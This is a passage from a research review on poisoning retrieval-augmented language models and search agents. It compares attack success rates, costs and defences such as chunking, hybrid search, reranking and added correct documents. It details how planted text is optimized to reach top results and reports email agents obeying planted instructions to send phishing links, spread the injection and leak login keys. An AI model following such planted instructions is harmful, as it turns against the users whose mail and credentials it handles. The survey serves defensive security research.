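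In January 2026, Chang and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the full question and could query the embedding model but had no white-box access to it. They sampled 100 questions from each of 11 collections and planted one item for each question. Every item contained the same instruction, which told the language model to give a fixed answer to any question.

The attacker's instruction never reached the top 5 search results on its own. Adding a short piece of text designed to raise its similarity to the question got it into the top 5 an average of 94% of the time.

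| Collection | Type of query | Documents | Planted item in top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Web searches | 8.8 million | 74.0% |
| FEVER | Claims to check | 5.4 million | 99.8% |
| HotpotQA | Questions that need several articles | 5.2 million | 100% |
| DBPedia | Searches for people, places and things | 4.6 million | 100% |
| Natural Questions | Questions answered in Wikipedia | 2.7 million | 98.6% |
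| TREC-COVID | Covid research | 171,000 | 87.6% |
| FiQA | Finance questions | 58,000 | 97.8% |
| SCIDOCS | Papers to cite | 26,000 | 100% |
| ArguAna | Counterarguments | 8,700 | 77.5% |
| SciFact | Scientific claims | 5,200 | 100% |
| NFCorpus | Medical questions | 3,600 | 100% |

The sizes of the three smallest collections come from other studies of the same data. Chang and colleagues list them at ten times these figures, apparently by mistake, so the range of sizes is wider than they report. Their conclusion that size doesn't predict success still holds, since the two hardest collections are the largest and one of the smallest.

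MS MARCO and ArguAna were the hardest datasets, though longer additions typically raised both above 80%. The MS MARCO figure is uncertain because its standard deviation across repeated runs was about 14 percentage points. A simple baseline that put the user's own question in front of the instruction reached the top 5 for only about 20% of ArguAna's queries, which average 193 words.

Chang and colleagues attribute the differences between collections to the competition level. On NFCorpus, where the attack never failed, this level averaged about 0.64. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for the questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. The MS MARCO comparison is stronger evidence because both groups of questions used the same corpus and embedding model. Some relationship is inevitable, since a planted item fails exactly when it scores below the competition level, but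 these averages suggest that the quality of the genuine answers decided many of the outcomes.

The attack is cheap. Building one item cost $0.21 with commercial models from OpenAI or Voyage AI, and at most $0.76 with one from Alibaba. With smaller open models, it took a few minutes on one graphics processor. The 2023 code took about four hours per passage, which Li and colleagues later cut to 15 minutes. But the $0.21 covers only one question. An attacker who built a separate item for each of 1,000 possible phrasings would pay about $210 and have to plant 1,000 items.

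### Planted text that needs no optimization

In the tests where unoptimized text was never retrieved, the planted instruction scored badly because it had nothing to do with the users' questions. Chang and colleagues also ran a smaller test with Contriever in which the planted text was instead a false answer to the question. Without any addition to help retrieval, it reached the top 5 for 46% of questions on MS MARCO, 56% on Natural Questions and 100% on HotpotQA.

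*Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* reports that planting five items targeted at each question produced an exposure rate of 100% on both SciFact and NFCorpus with a small pretrained embedding model. Adding a malicious message barely changed the rate on SciFact and lowered it to 98.8% on NFCorpus.

An attacker who wants to spread a false claim about brake pads can write a page about brake pads, which will have about the same chance of being retrieved as an honest page. An instruction to forward a file is harder to get retrieved because it doesn't resemble a question about brakes.

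Meaningless text can score highly in embedding search. Gupta (2026), in *NONSENSE*, used only the embedding model's scores to build strings made mostly of punctuation and stray letters. The strings contained no words of three or more letters from the question. Gupta tested five embedding models on seven collections, with 256 questions for each pairing of model and collection, and compared each string with the best passage that human judges had marked relevant.

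On average, the optimized strings outscored the best relevant passage in 32 of the 35 pairings. In 28 of them, the typical optimized string ranked first in the whole corpus. Random strings almost never won. BM25 ranked the optimized strings first in only 1.9% of cases. On ColBERTv2, a later version of ColBERT, genuine passages scored higher than the optimized strings on five of the seven collections.

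The strings are meaningless, so at most they could crowd out text useful to an agent. They matter because they show that a high similarity score, even the highest in the corpus, is not evidence that a text is relevant.

ArguAna accounted for all three pairings in which genuine passages scored higher. It was also the hardest collection for the 2023 passages and the second hardest for Chang and colleagues. Gupta's measurements suggest that ArguAna is hard because its relevant passages score unusually high. On BGE-M3, one of the five models, the best relevant passage scored 0.76 on average in ArguAna and between 0.53 and 0.65 in the other collections. A good counterargument discusses the same subject at similar length, so it closely resembles the query. But on E5, another of the five models, the strings beat the best relevant passage for 99% of ArguAna's queries.

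### Whether stronger embedding models are safer

Chang and colleagues repeated their test on FiQA with eight embedding models, from a 110-million-parameter version of Contriever to an 8-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen series. The eight included commercial models from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba. The attack succeeded almost every time, and they conclude that larger, newer or proprietary models give no protection. It seems to have worked less often on OpenAI's model, since they report a success rate of 80% for that model elsewhere in the same study.

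A test can't show which models are harder to attack when nearly every attack succeeds. Ben-Tov and Sharif had this problem when they targeted single known questions, because their attack succeeded 100% of the time on all nine models. Success rates differed widely between models once the attack passages had to cover unseen questions on a topic.

Models also differ when the attacker faces other limits. DPR and Dragon+ resisted Li and colleagues' attack without questions, but Contriever did not. In Gupta's tests, where the strings could not use the question's words, success rates across the seven collections ranged from 92% to 99% on E5 and from 19% to 95% on BGE-M3.

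The choice of embedding model offers little protection against an attacker who knows the question and can query the model, but it can matter a lot against one who has to guess. A newer model isn't necessarily safer, since Ben-Tov and Sharif found that a small Qwen3 model was about as vulnerable on single topics as the average of the older models they tested.

### Transfer between embedding models

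An attacker who can't query the target's embedding model could build planted text using a different model and hope it is also effective against the target's. The studies have conflicting results on how well this works.

| Study | What the planted text had to match | Result on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues, 2023 | Many unseen questions | Under 0.5% between similar models, none between different families |
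| Li and colleagues, 2025 | Many unseen questions | 0% for most pairs of seven models |
| Chang and colleagues, January 2026 | One known question | From 10% to high rates, depending on the pair |
| Gupta, November 2026 | One known question, without using its words | Limited among three models |

In 2026 tests by Chang and colleagues, text built on one embedding model varied widely in how well it worked on others. Text built on one Qwen model worked well on the other Qwen models, but text built on the smallest Qwen model reached the top 5 for only 10% of questions on OpenAI's model. Text built on OpenAI's model reached the top 5 for an average of 74% of questions across the models tested, and for more than 60% on every model except Contriever.

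These studies differ in several ways, so none of them isolates the cause. One likely reason is the number of questions. The 2023 passages had to score well on thousands of questions, and on Contriever they did so largely through unusually long embeddings. Another model may not give the same passage a long embedding, and length has no effect on scores in a model that uses cosine similarity. The 2026 items had to match only one question, and the researchers scored them by cosine similarity from the start.

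Shared vocabulary probably matters too. An item for a question about fantasy novels may contain words about books and series, which most embedding models will place near the question. Gupta's strings give some support to this explanation. Like the items of Chang and colleagues, each string was designed to have high cosine similarity to a single known question. But the strings contained almost no real words and transferred poorly.

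Li and colleagues suggest instead that white-box attacks transfer badly because they rely on the internal workings of one model, while other models represent the same tokens differently. That may be part of the reason, but Gupta used only scores and still saw little transfer.

Li, Lupart and colleagues tried their planted texts on other kinds of retrieval model and found somewhat better transfer than with the 2023 method. They used the easier test of outranking the lowest-scoring relevant document, so their rates can't be compared with those in the table. A crude baseline that kept most of the original document's words transferred best, which also fits the vocabulary explanation.

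The average of 74% may not be typical of live systems. Four of the eight models belong to the Qwen series, so the average gives extra weight to similar models. The transfer test also used only FiQA, a collection on which the attack was already easy. Nobody has shown that the same text would transfer on MS MARCO, where genuine documents compete more strongly. Chang and colleagues suspect that an attacker needs to know, or guess well, what kind of embedding model the target uses.

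### What the benchmark design leaves out

In all of these experiments, the researchers put the planted text directly into the corpus, so they didn't have to get a page indexed, avoid a spam filter or keep a comment online until someone searched.

The main tests use embedding search alone. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that hybrid search and rerankers could weaken their attack, but they tested neither. The BM25 results suggest that adding lexical search would stop many of the meaningless passages. It would probably be less effective against a false answer in plain language, because such an answer shares words with the question. Chunking can also separate a planted message from the text that helps it rank, but the passages in these collections are mostly short enough to embed whole.

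The genuine documents in a benchmark don't change in response to an attack either. On the web, companies compete for valuable searches and rewrite their pages to rank higher. This could make the competition level much higher for a question about the best bicycle insurance than for a typical benchmark question, but leave obscure questions as exposed as before.

In these experiments, the researchers choose a question and then search for exactly that question. An agent may write several queries of its own, as it did in separate email tests by Chang and colleagues. The 98.6% success rate on Natural Questions is the chance of exposure once a search uses the question the attacker prepared for. If only one run in 100 included that search, and the planted item never appeared for other queries, the exposure rate would be about 1%.

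## Experiments with complete retrieval pipelines

Most of the benchmark experiments ran a single embedding search over short passages. Deployed systems also split pages into chunks, and many add lexical search and a reranker. For common questions, they also retrieve several correct documents. Any of these differences can push planted text out of the top-k or weaken its effect on the answer.

Studies of complete retrieval pipelines usually start from PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2025. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then plants a few texts meant to rank well for the question and make the model give that answer. According to *TRIS* (2026), a paper on a defence, this was the first systematic demonstration of poisoning against language models that use retrieval, and five planted texts per question gave a success rate above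 90%. The tests used the Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO corpora, which each contain between 2.7 and 8.8 million genuine texts.

Success here means that the system gives the attacker's answer. Most of the studies below use this measure, which combines exposure with what the model does after reading the planted text.

### Splitting pages into chunks

Chunking can cut a planted text in two. The system then scores each piece separately, and neither piece may match the question as well as the whole text did. Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, measured this loss on Natural Questions by comparing a document's best chunk with the whole document:

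retention = (highest similarity score among the chunks) / (similarity score of the whole document)

With chunks of 128 characters, or about 20 words, the median retention for PoisonedRAG was 0.32. At that rate, the best chunk of a text that scored 0.80 as a whole would score about 0.26, far below the competition levels of 0.6 to 0.8 that Chang, Bao and colleagues measured. With chunks of 512 characters, the median was about 0.71. Nie and colleagues' own attack, designed with chunking in mind, had medians of 0.81 and 0.95.

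The figure of 0.32 is surprisingly low. PoisonedRAG's planted texts contain the user's question, and most questions in this collection are much shorter than 128 characters. Unless a chunk boundary splits the question, one chunk should keep most of the planted text's similarity to the query.

Chunks in working systems can also be much larger. OpenAI's default is 800 tokens, or roughly 3,000 characters, with a 400-token overlap, so any passage of up to 400 tokens fits whole inside at least one chunk. The overlap helps keep both genuine answers and short planted texts intact.

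In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) planted texts averaging 31 words in ordinary documents. Their attack became slightly less successful as chunks grew, because more unrelated material diluted the planted text in each chunk. Some older attacks became more successful, because larger chunks split their planted texts less often.

AuthChain, one of the older attacks, plants a single document per question. Its texts averaged 115 words, which was usually too long for the 128-token chunks in the main tests. On questions about the Harry Potter books, with Llama3-8B writing the answers, AuthChain succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 88% for the new attack.

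Some systems use late chunking, in which the embedding model reads the whole document before the system divides it, so each chunk's embedding reflects the text around it. With 128-character chunks, late chunking lowered the success rate of Nie and colleagues' own attack from just over 80% to just over 70%. With 512-character chunks, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time with or without late chunking.

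Chunking mainly stops planted texts that are too long to fit in one chunk. Designers choose the chunk size to improve answers, so this protection is accidental, and larger or overlapping chunks remove much of it.

### Adding lexical search

Hybrid search should push down a planted text that matches the question's meaning but shares few of its words. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested a version that adds the two scores, after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1 for every query:

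score = α × (embedding score) + (1 − α) × (BM25 score)

Suppose α is 0.7 and a planted text has the best embedding score, 1, and the worst BM25 score, 0, for a total of 0.70. A genuine answer with an embedding score of 0.8 and a BM25 score of 0.6 has a total of 0.74 and outranks it.

Thornton ran 50 attacks on 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site about computer security. Each attack planted two documents designed to work together, and the pair counted as retrieved only if both reached the top 5 results. This happened in 38% of attacks under embedding search alone and in none under hybrid search, even when embeddings made up 70% of the score. With only 50 attacks, the true rate under hybrid search could still be as high as about 6%.

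Those attacks targeted only the embedding score. When Thornton tested attacks aimed at both scores, the pair reached the top 5 in all 25 trials, whatever the value of α. The 20% to 44% success rate in the paper's summary counts only pairs that also stayed out of the results for most harmless queries, so the 100% rate is the better measure of whether planted text reaches the model. The rate on the full site may be lower, because these trials used a sample of 2,000 documents, where planted text had less competition.

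On a different corpus, a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, hybrid search also failed against the simpler attacks. Attacks aimed only at the embedding score reached the top 5 in all 25 trials, with or without BM25. This is probably because the sample held few articles about computer security, so hardly any genuine document matched the query in both words and meaning. In the formula above, a genuine document with the best BM25 score but an embedding score of only 0.3 has a total of 0.51, while the planted text has 0.70. Like embedding search, hybrid search therefore needs a corpus with good genuine answers to keep planted text out of the top results.

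Plain text that shares the question's words can rank high in both keyword and embedding search without optimization. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted texts that repeated the query reached the top 10 under hybrid search for 100% of queries on SciFact and 91% on NFCorpus. With BM25 alone, the figures were 100% and 88%. The study paired BM25 with latent semantic analysis, an embedding method from around 1990, so the exact figures may not apply to current systems. But in the same study, similar texts reached the top 10 for every query on a modern embedding model, and merging two rankings barely changes the position of a text near the top of both.

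Hu and colleagues got a similar result with an attack they trained to match questions in both words and meaning. BM25 and an open-source hybrid search engine retrieved the attack's planted texts almost every time.

### Reranking

A reranker can lower the rank of a text whose embedding is close to the question's but which doesn't answer the question. Suppose the first search returns 50 candidates with a planted text in third place, and the reranker moves it to twentieth. If the system passes on only the top five, the planted text doesn't reach the model. Reranking can't keep it out if the system reranks only five texts and passes on all of them.

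A June 2026 study by Nie and colleagues compared a simple system with one that adds chunking and reranking. The datasets were Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, the retrievers were Contriever, ANCE and DPR, and the rerankers were MonoT5 and BGE-Reranker-Base. Six language models wrote the answers. The table gives attack success rates with GPT-4o, first in the simple system and then in the full one. Joint-GCG optimizes planted text for both the retriever and the language model, The RAG Paradox targets systems that cite web pages, and CRCP is the study's own attack.

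| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88% → 13% | 88% → 17% | 85% → 15% |
| The RAG Paradox | 90% → 15% | 85% → 15% | 89% → 16% |
| Joint-GCG | 94% → 32% | 94% → 35% | 90% → 36% |
| CRCP | 93% → 92% | 93% → 92% | 90% → 89% |

The other five language models gave similar results. On Natural Questions, GPT-4o answered 45% of questions correctly in the full system with no attack, 40% under PoisonedRAG and 14% under CRCP.

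The drop for the older attacks is weak evidence that such a system is safe, because an attack designed for it lost almost none of its effectiveness. A version of CRCP built only to do well in embedding search succeeded just 14% of the time in the full system, so the added stages protected against attackers who had not planned for them.

CRCP's figures are for a well-informed attacker. In the main setting, the attacker has open models of the same general type as the target's, including its reranker, but doesn't know the target's exact chunk size. The attack could succeed less often against an unfamiliar type of reranker.

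Chunking and reranking changed together, so the table can't show how much reranking contributes by itself. The paper also contradicts itself in places. For example, the loss from removing one part of CRCP is 19 points in the text but 49 in the paper's table. Small differences in the results may therefore be unreliable, but the gap between 13% and 92% is probably too large for such errors to explain.

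Hu and colleagues found a much smaller effect. With a related reranker, BGE-reranker-large, their own attack fell from 88% to 78%, while AuthChain barely changed, at 55%. They attribute this to the order of the retrieved texts having little effect on the answer. This suggests that their reranker only reordered texts the model would have read anyway, whereas the one in the June study determined which chunks reached the model. If so, the number of candidates a reranker can discard may matter more than which reranker a system uses.

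Some rerankers aim for variety instead of a better match. Maximal marginal relevance picks the most relevant text first, then favours texts that differ from those already picked. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, exposure stayed at 100% on SciFact and 91% on NFCorpus with this method, while ranking quality on SciFact improved from 0.183 to 0.234. Both results make sense if the method removed some of the five near-identical planted texts but kept at least one.

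### Several correct documents

Correct documents make it harder for planted text to reach the top-k, and those that reach the top-k themselves give the model evidence against the false answer.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues object in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones in the top-k. They examined 50 queries from Natural Questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant texts in the top 5. PoisonedRAG planted five texts per question, enough to fill all five places. Planting that many on a real website is harder and more likely to attract attention.

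This objection goes too far. Outnumbering the correct texts helps an attacker but isn't necessary. In the objecting paper's own tests with GPT-4o, a single PoisonedRAG text still produced the attacker's answer for 52% to 67% of questions.

Two papers from 2025 present attacks that need only one planted document per question. CorruptRAG, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, has two versions, AS and AK, and assumes an attacker who knows the correct answer but has no access to the retriever. Chang, Li and colleagues present AuthChain in *One Shot Dominance*. Both papers used Contriever to retrieve the top five documents and tested 100 questions per dataset. The table shows the attacks' success rates with GPT-4o and one planted document.

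| Study | Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | PoisonedRAG | 52% | 67% | 61% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | CorruptRAG-AS | 89% | 84% | 85% |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | CorruptRAG-AK | 85% | 89% | 88% |
| *One Shot Dominance* | PoisonedRAG | 44% | 54% | 25% |
| *One Shot Dominance* | AuthChain | 81% | 88% | 84% |

AuthChain succeeded on 78% of questions from Natural Questions, 87% from HotpotQA and 82% from MS MARCO, averaged over six language models. The table doesn't show whether AuthChain is better or worse than CorruptRAG, because the two papers' results for PoisonedRAG on MS MARCO differ by 36 points.

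The newer attacks gained their advantage after retrieval, not by ranking higher. On MS MARCO, the retriever returned PoisonedRAG's text for 93% of questions in *One Shot Dominance* and AuthChain's for 91%. Dividing each attack's success rate by its retrieval rate shows that GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in about 27% of the cases where PoisonedRAG's text was retrieved, compared with 92% for AuthChain's. The gap between retrieval and success was most extreme for the 2023 passages of Zhong and colleagues. In the CorruptRAG tests, these passages reached the top 5 for at least 99% of questions but produced the attacker's answer for at most 7% with GPT-4o, because they contained no message.

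Chang, Li and colleagues also varied the share of correct documents among the texts they gave the model. With equal numbers of correct and false documents, GPT-4o repeated a plain false answer 18% of the time. When three quarters of the documents were correct, this fell to 2.5%. The larger share of correct documents helped less when the false ones also appeared to have authoritative backing, as the rate then fell only from 56% to 46%.

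### Thirteen attacks under the same conditions

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared 13 attacks and seven defences on five question sets. They used Contriever with cosine similarity to retrieve the top five texts for each question, and GPT-4o-mini to generate the answers. They also made two harder versions of each set by adding 5 or 30 correct texts for every target question. The benchmark leaves out AuthChain. The team includes the developers of CorruptRAG.

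The table shows success rates for five of the attacks. JamInject is designed to make the system refuse to answer a chosen question. AgentPoison, as adapted for the benchmark, is designed to do the same for any question that contains a trigger phrase.

| Attack | Natural Questions: original / +5 / +30 | MS MARCO: original / +5 / +30 |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% / 11% / 3% | 81% / 30% / 8% |
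| CorruptRAG-AS | 89% / 14% / 0% | 76% / 7% / 2% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% / 50% / 20% | 96% / 66% / 44% |
| JamInject | 85% / 3% / 2% | 68% / 0% / 0% |
| AgentPoison | 99% / 5% / 3% | 100% / 3% / 2% |

PoisonedRAG's 62% success rate is well below the original result of over 90%, although its texts filled almost the whole top 5. The original experiments used Google's PaLM 2, which is no longer available. When GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o-mini wrote the planted texts, the success rate rose to 84%, so much of the gap came from how persuasive the texts were.

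Two of the 13 attacks did badly even on the original sets. BadRAG succeeded 35% of the time on Natural Questions, and Phantom never did. When the researchers replaced cosine similarity with the dot product, the rates rose to 81% and 97%, which is consistent with the benchmark experiments, where dot-product models were more vulnerable.

The added correct texts worked by displacing PoisonedRAG's texts from the retrieved results. On the original Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG's texts held an average of 4.8 of the five places. That fell to 2.4 with five correct texts added per question, and to about one with 30. With five added, CorruptRAG-AK held fewer places than PoisonedRAG (2.0) but succeeded 50% of the time, compared with PoisonedRAG's 11%. Its advantage again came from how the model used the text.

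CorruptRAG-AS failed instead because its text seldom reached the model, holding an average of 0.35 places in the top-k after the same addition. This conflicts with the CorruptRAG paper, in which adding correct knowledge lowered the AS version's success only from 97% to 80%. In that test, the planted text may have stayed in the top-k alongside the correct documents that contradicted it. The benchmark's introduction also names AS as the version that remains effective on the harder sets, but its results show that this was AK.

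Unlike adding correct texts, increasing k, the number of texts retrieved, made little difference to most attacks on the original Natural Questions, because the extra results were mostly irrelevant. On the harder versions, a larger k brought in more planted texts but also more correct ones, and most attacks were no more successful.

Chunking, hybrid search and reranking each failed against at least one attack designed with them in mind. Adding correct texts is a stronger defense, since it weakened even CorruptRAG, which is designed to beat correct documents. But the effect is probably smaller in practice than in the benchmark, because each added text began with the exact target question, which few real pages do, and none of the 13 attacks was designed to outrank such texts. Even with 30 added texts per question, CorruptRAG-AK succeeded 44% of the time on MS MARCO.

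The correct texts also protect only the questions they answer. The largest addition to Natural Questions was 3,000 texts, about 0.1% of the corpus, and it did not protect questions on other subjects. An attacker who can choose the question has good reason to pick one that few texts in the corpus cover, such as the question about the old folding bike's hinge.

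## Experiments on predicting queries and on agents that write their own searches

Most of the pipeline experiments assumed that the attacker knew the user's exact question. *InceptionRAG* (2026), a paper on poisoning RAG systems, points out that in practice attackers have to plant their text before the user asks anything. If the question is worded even slightly differently than the attacker expected, the planted text shares fewer words with it and can rank lower. Agents make the wording even harder to predict because they write their own searches.

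Ben-Tov and Sharif's benchmark tests covered three levels of attacker knowledge: the exact question, a sample of questions on the same topic, and a sample of questions on mixed subjects. Their attack always succeeded when the attacker knew the exact question and seldom when the attacker had only the mixed sample.

Papers don't always label these levels clearly. *POISONCRAFT* (2025), another attack on RAG systems, assumes an attacker who doesn't know users' questions or even their topics. But this attacker also has white-box access to the embedding model and a separate set of questions similar to those real users ask, and these questions reveal a good deal about what people will search for. Li and Lupart argue that real questions are harder to obtain than a sample of the corpus, which anyone can collect by running searches and saving the results. Li and colleagues found that attacks built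 from such a sample alone worked on some embedding models but had little effect on others.

### Knowing part of the question

An attacker might guess only a few of the words in a question. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* measured how much this helps. For each question, the attacker planted five items and knew either two or four randomly chosen words or the whole question. The word counts below leave out very short and very common words. Exposure means a planted item reached the top 10 under hybrid search.

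| Questions | Average words | Exposure, two words known | Exposure, four words known | Exposure, whole question known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, all 300 | 8.3 | 50.7% | 94.0% | 100% |
| SciFact, the 162 longest | 10.6 | 39.5% | 89.5% | 100% |
| NFCorpus, all 323 | 2.5 | 84.8% | 90.1% | 91.0% |

The NFCorpus row is weak evidence about partial knowledge, because two words were the entire question in 58% of cases. The long SciFact questions are a better test, because two words made up a fifth of the average question and four words two fifths. An attacker who knew less than half of the question did nearly as well as one who knew all of it.

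These figures probably overstate how well a real attacker would do, because a real attacker's guesses can be wrong. In the study, the words the attacker knew were always in the question. An attacker who guesses "squeal" gets no lexical match if the cyclist writes "squeak". A modern embedding model would treat the two words as related, but the study tested partial knowledge only with BM25 and latent semantic analysis.

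Planted text can also turn up for questions it wasn't written for. When the researchers planted five items for every NFCorpus question at once, embedding search returned an item written for that question in 80.5% of cases and at least one planted item, written for any question, in 96.6%. That took 1,615 planted items, or 31% of the corpus, which is far more than most attackers could plant.

### Email agents that reword the question

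Suppose an attacker knows the cyclist's full question and writes planted text to match it. If the agent instead searches for "fix squeaky bicycle brakes", the retrieval step ranks the planted text against a query it wasn't written to match. This should make attacks less reliable, to a degree that depends on how much the agent's query differs from the question.

Chang and colleagues tested this with emails from Enron, an American energy company whose internal mail became public after it collapsed. They used the mailbox of one person with more than 50 sent and received emails. Claude Sonnet 4 generated ten frequently asked questions from the mail history, and the researchers planted one email for each question. The agent ran on GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, both now old models, and could search the mailbox, send email, look up contacts and run Python code. The researchers repeated each test five times.

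The agents often reworded the questions, sometimes heavily, but the planted emails still reached the top 5 in at least 98% of cases. The agents' next actions varied much more. Each range in the table covers two versions of the optimized email.

| Aim of the planted email | GPT-4o complied | GPT-4o-mini complied |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent give a fixed answer | 2–16% | 0–4% |
| Put a phishing link in an email the agent sends | 66–84% | 64–74% |
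| Make that email carry the planted instructions onward | 0–18% | 46–64% |
| Send a phishing link to all contacts | 92–98% | 58–84% |
| Run code that leaks private login keys | 2–4% | 22–26% |
| The same, with several cooperating agents | 72–80% | 36–42% |

Several of these attacks would have had similar results in a test that assumed perfect retrieval. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the code-running instruction directly, without any search, it complied only 2% of the time, so retrieval was not what protected the user in that case.

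Chang and colleagues say the jump to 72–80% came from dividing the work among agents. The agent that runs the code never sees the planted email or the user's question, so it may treat the code as a safe request from a teammate. This explanation is plausible, but they also wrote the instruction differently in this test, so the results don't show how much each change contributed.

The retrieval results are weaker evidence about the effect of rewording the user's question than they first appear. As a comparison, Chang and colleagues planted emails that simply repeated the question. These reached the top 5 every time in four of the five single-agent and multi-agent tasks. In the fifth, which used the self-spreading email, the rate was 56% with GPT-4o and 63% with GPT-4o-mini. In the other four tasks, either the rewording was too mild or the competition from other emails was too weak to keep out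 even this crude text. Chang and colleagues chose subjects on which the mailbox held many relevant emails, but one person's mail is a small corpus compared with the web.

Newer models may also search differently. If a model splits a question into several narrow searches, a single planted email could be harder to match, or it could have more chances to be retrieved.

### Agents that plan several searches

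Deep research agents run tens or hundreds of searches before writing a report. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, reviewed 34 studies of these and related systems. They point out that most work on RAG poisoning assumes the attacker knows the query, has access to the retriever and faces a single search, and that these assumptions fail for deep research agents.

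Later searches also depend on what the earlier ones returned. If the cyclist's agent reads that oil on the rotor can make brakes squeal, it may then search for ways to clean a rotor, which the cyclist's question didn't mention.

Luo and colleagues write that repeated search can dilute planted text, because the agent finds other sources and compares them, but can also amplify planted text that the agent reads early, because that text can influence its later searches. Their experiment offers some support for the second effect. In 3,520 simulated research runs, they tested planted text meant to change the criteria an agent uses to compare products. The attacker's product became the top recommendation in 16% to 28% of reports. Ordinary promotional text and planted instructions had almost no effect with the same budget.

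*KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) tested an attack that aims to divert an agent's later searches. The attacker can publish documents that the agent's search tool indexes, but has no access to the model, its instructions or the retriever. The attacker also knows the user's question, and can put it to the agent beforehand and watch which searches it runs. Some commercial services display their searches to users.

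The researchers tested two agent designs, ReAct and WebThinker, each with two open language models, on three sets of multi-step questions. ReAct alternates between reasoning and searching, and WebThinker is built for models trained to reason at length. The table gives the share of answers that contained the attacker's chosen response.

| Agent design | Five earlier attacks | KidnapRAG |
|---|---|---|
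| ReAct | 0–46% | 39–78% |
| WebThinker | 0–10% | 23–57% |

PoisonedRAG, one of the earlier attacks, never exceeded a 10% success rate, although it had succeeded more than 90% of the time in its original tests on simple RAG systems. The difference can't all be attributed to repeated search, because the target response here was a harmful phrase, which a model may refuse to repeat, while PoisonedRAG's original targets were plausible false answers.

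These results also provide little evidence about whether an attacker can predict an agent's searches. To compare the attacks fairly, Choi and colleagues gave every attack the searches they had observed, along with five planted documents tailored to each search. They wanted to measure what happens once the agent retrieves the documents.

They ran a separate test in which the attacker couldn't see the agent's searches or reasoning. It covered only WebThinker.

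| Model and question set | Searches visible | Searches hidden |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, HotpotQA | 51% | 38% |
| QwQ-32B, MuSiQue | 57% | 30% |
| QwQ-32B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 46% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, HotpotQA | 23% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, MuSiQue | 53% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 39% | 24% |

Hiding the searches lowered the success rate in five of the six comparisons but never stopped the attack. The earlier attacks shown for comparison had success rates of at most 14%. The attacker still knew the user's question in this test, however. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that on the real web, planted documents would have to get indexed and compete with established sites.

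### Having a sample of questions

An attacker with a sample of questions hopes that text built to match them will also match new ones. Zhong and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can work across many subjects. Ben-Tov and Sharif's tests on single topics show how much harder it is to match new questions than a known one.

Planted text that repeated a known question reached the top 10 for between 31% and 96% of questions, depending on the embedding model. Text that repeated sample questions about a topic mostly failed on new questions about that topic, except with Contriever, the model that had proved unusually easy to attack. Repetition seems to depend on the specific wording of a question, and it loses most of its advantage when the wording changes.

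Optimized text did much better. Ten passages reached the top 100 for nearly all of the unseen questions on every model, which matters for agents that read far down the results or pass many candidates to a reranker. Ben-Tov and Sharif also found that an attacker could use questions generated by a language model instead of a sample of real users' questions.

Passages can also work on question sets that the attacker never sampled. Passages built from a broad sample of MS MARCO questions reached the top 10 more often in narrow collections, such as finance and scientific claims, than in MS MARCO itself. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that a varied sample happens to cover the narrower subjects. None of these tests involved an agent that rewrote the questions.

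### Pages that return for many phrasings

An attacker can avoid predicting queries by adding text to a page that already ranks well. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov studied this approach in May 2026. Their attacker knows only the topic, so the attack depends on the same page coming up for differently worded questions. They counted a page as recurring if an agent retrieved it for at least two questions on the same topic.

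The researchers began with 230 questions on 199 topics and had GPT-5.1 write ten rephrasings of each, varying the grammar, formality, urgency and location. From the resulting 4,334 questions, they sampled 176 on 11 topics, including restaurants, antivirus software, cryptocurrency and cancelling an internet contract. They had chosen the wider set to cover topics where people look for other users' opinions and where someone could benefit from manipulation, so the results don't represent web searches in general.

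They ran the questions through Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, which all received Google results through the same service.

| System | Pages retrieved per question | Share of user-generated pages | Recurring user-generated pages | Most questions sharing one such page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 16.7% | 54 | 13 |
| STORM | 28.4 | 18.7% | 163 | 16 |
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 23.4% | 40 | 11 |

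Every system retrieved at least one recurring user-generated page in 10 or more of the 11 topics. Reddit supplied between 54% and 71% of the user-generated pages. Co-STORM and STORM had 37 recurring pages in common, so one edit to a shared page could reach users of both.

Recurrence varied widely by topic. STORM found 48 recurring pages on cancelling service with Comcast, an American internet provider, but only one on weight-loss supplements, possibly because health authorities fill more of the results there. A page counted as recurring if it came up for just two of the 33 Comcast questions. That is a low threshold, since an attacker needs the few pages that come up for a large share of the questions.

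### Simulating an edited page

Zhang and colleagues planted text without editing any real pages. Their program, GEOSTORM, sits between the agent and the search service. If a search returns the target page, GEOSTORM adds text promoting an invented product or service to the page's content before the agent reads it. Otherwise, it changes nothing.

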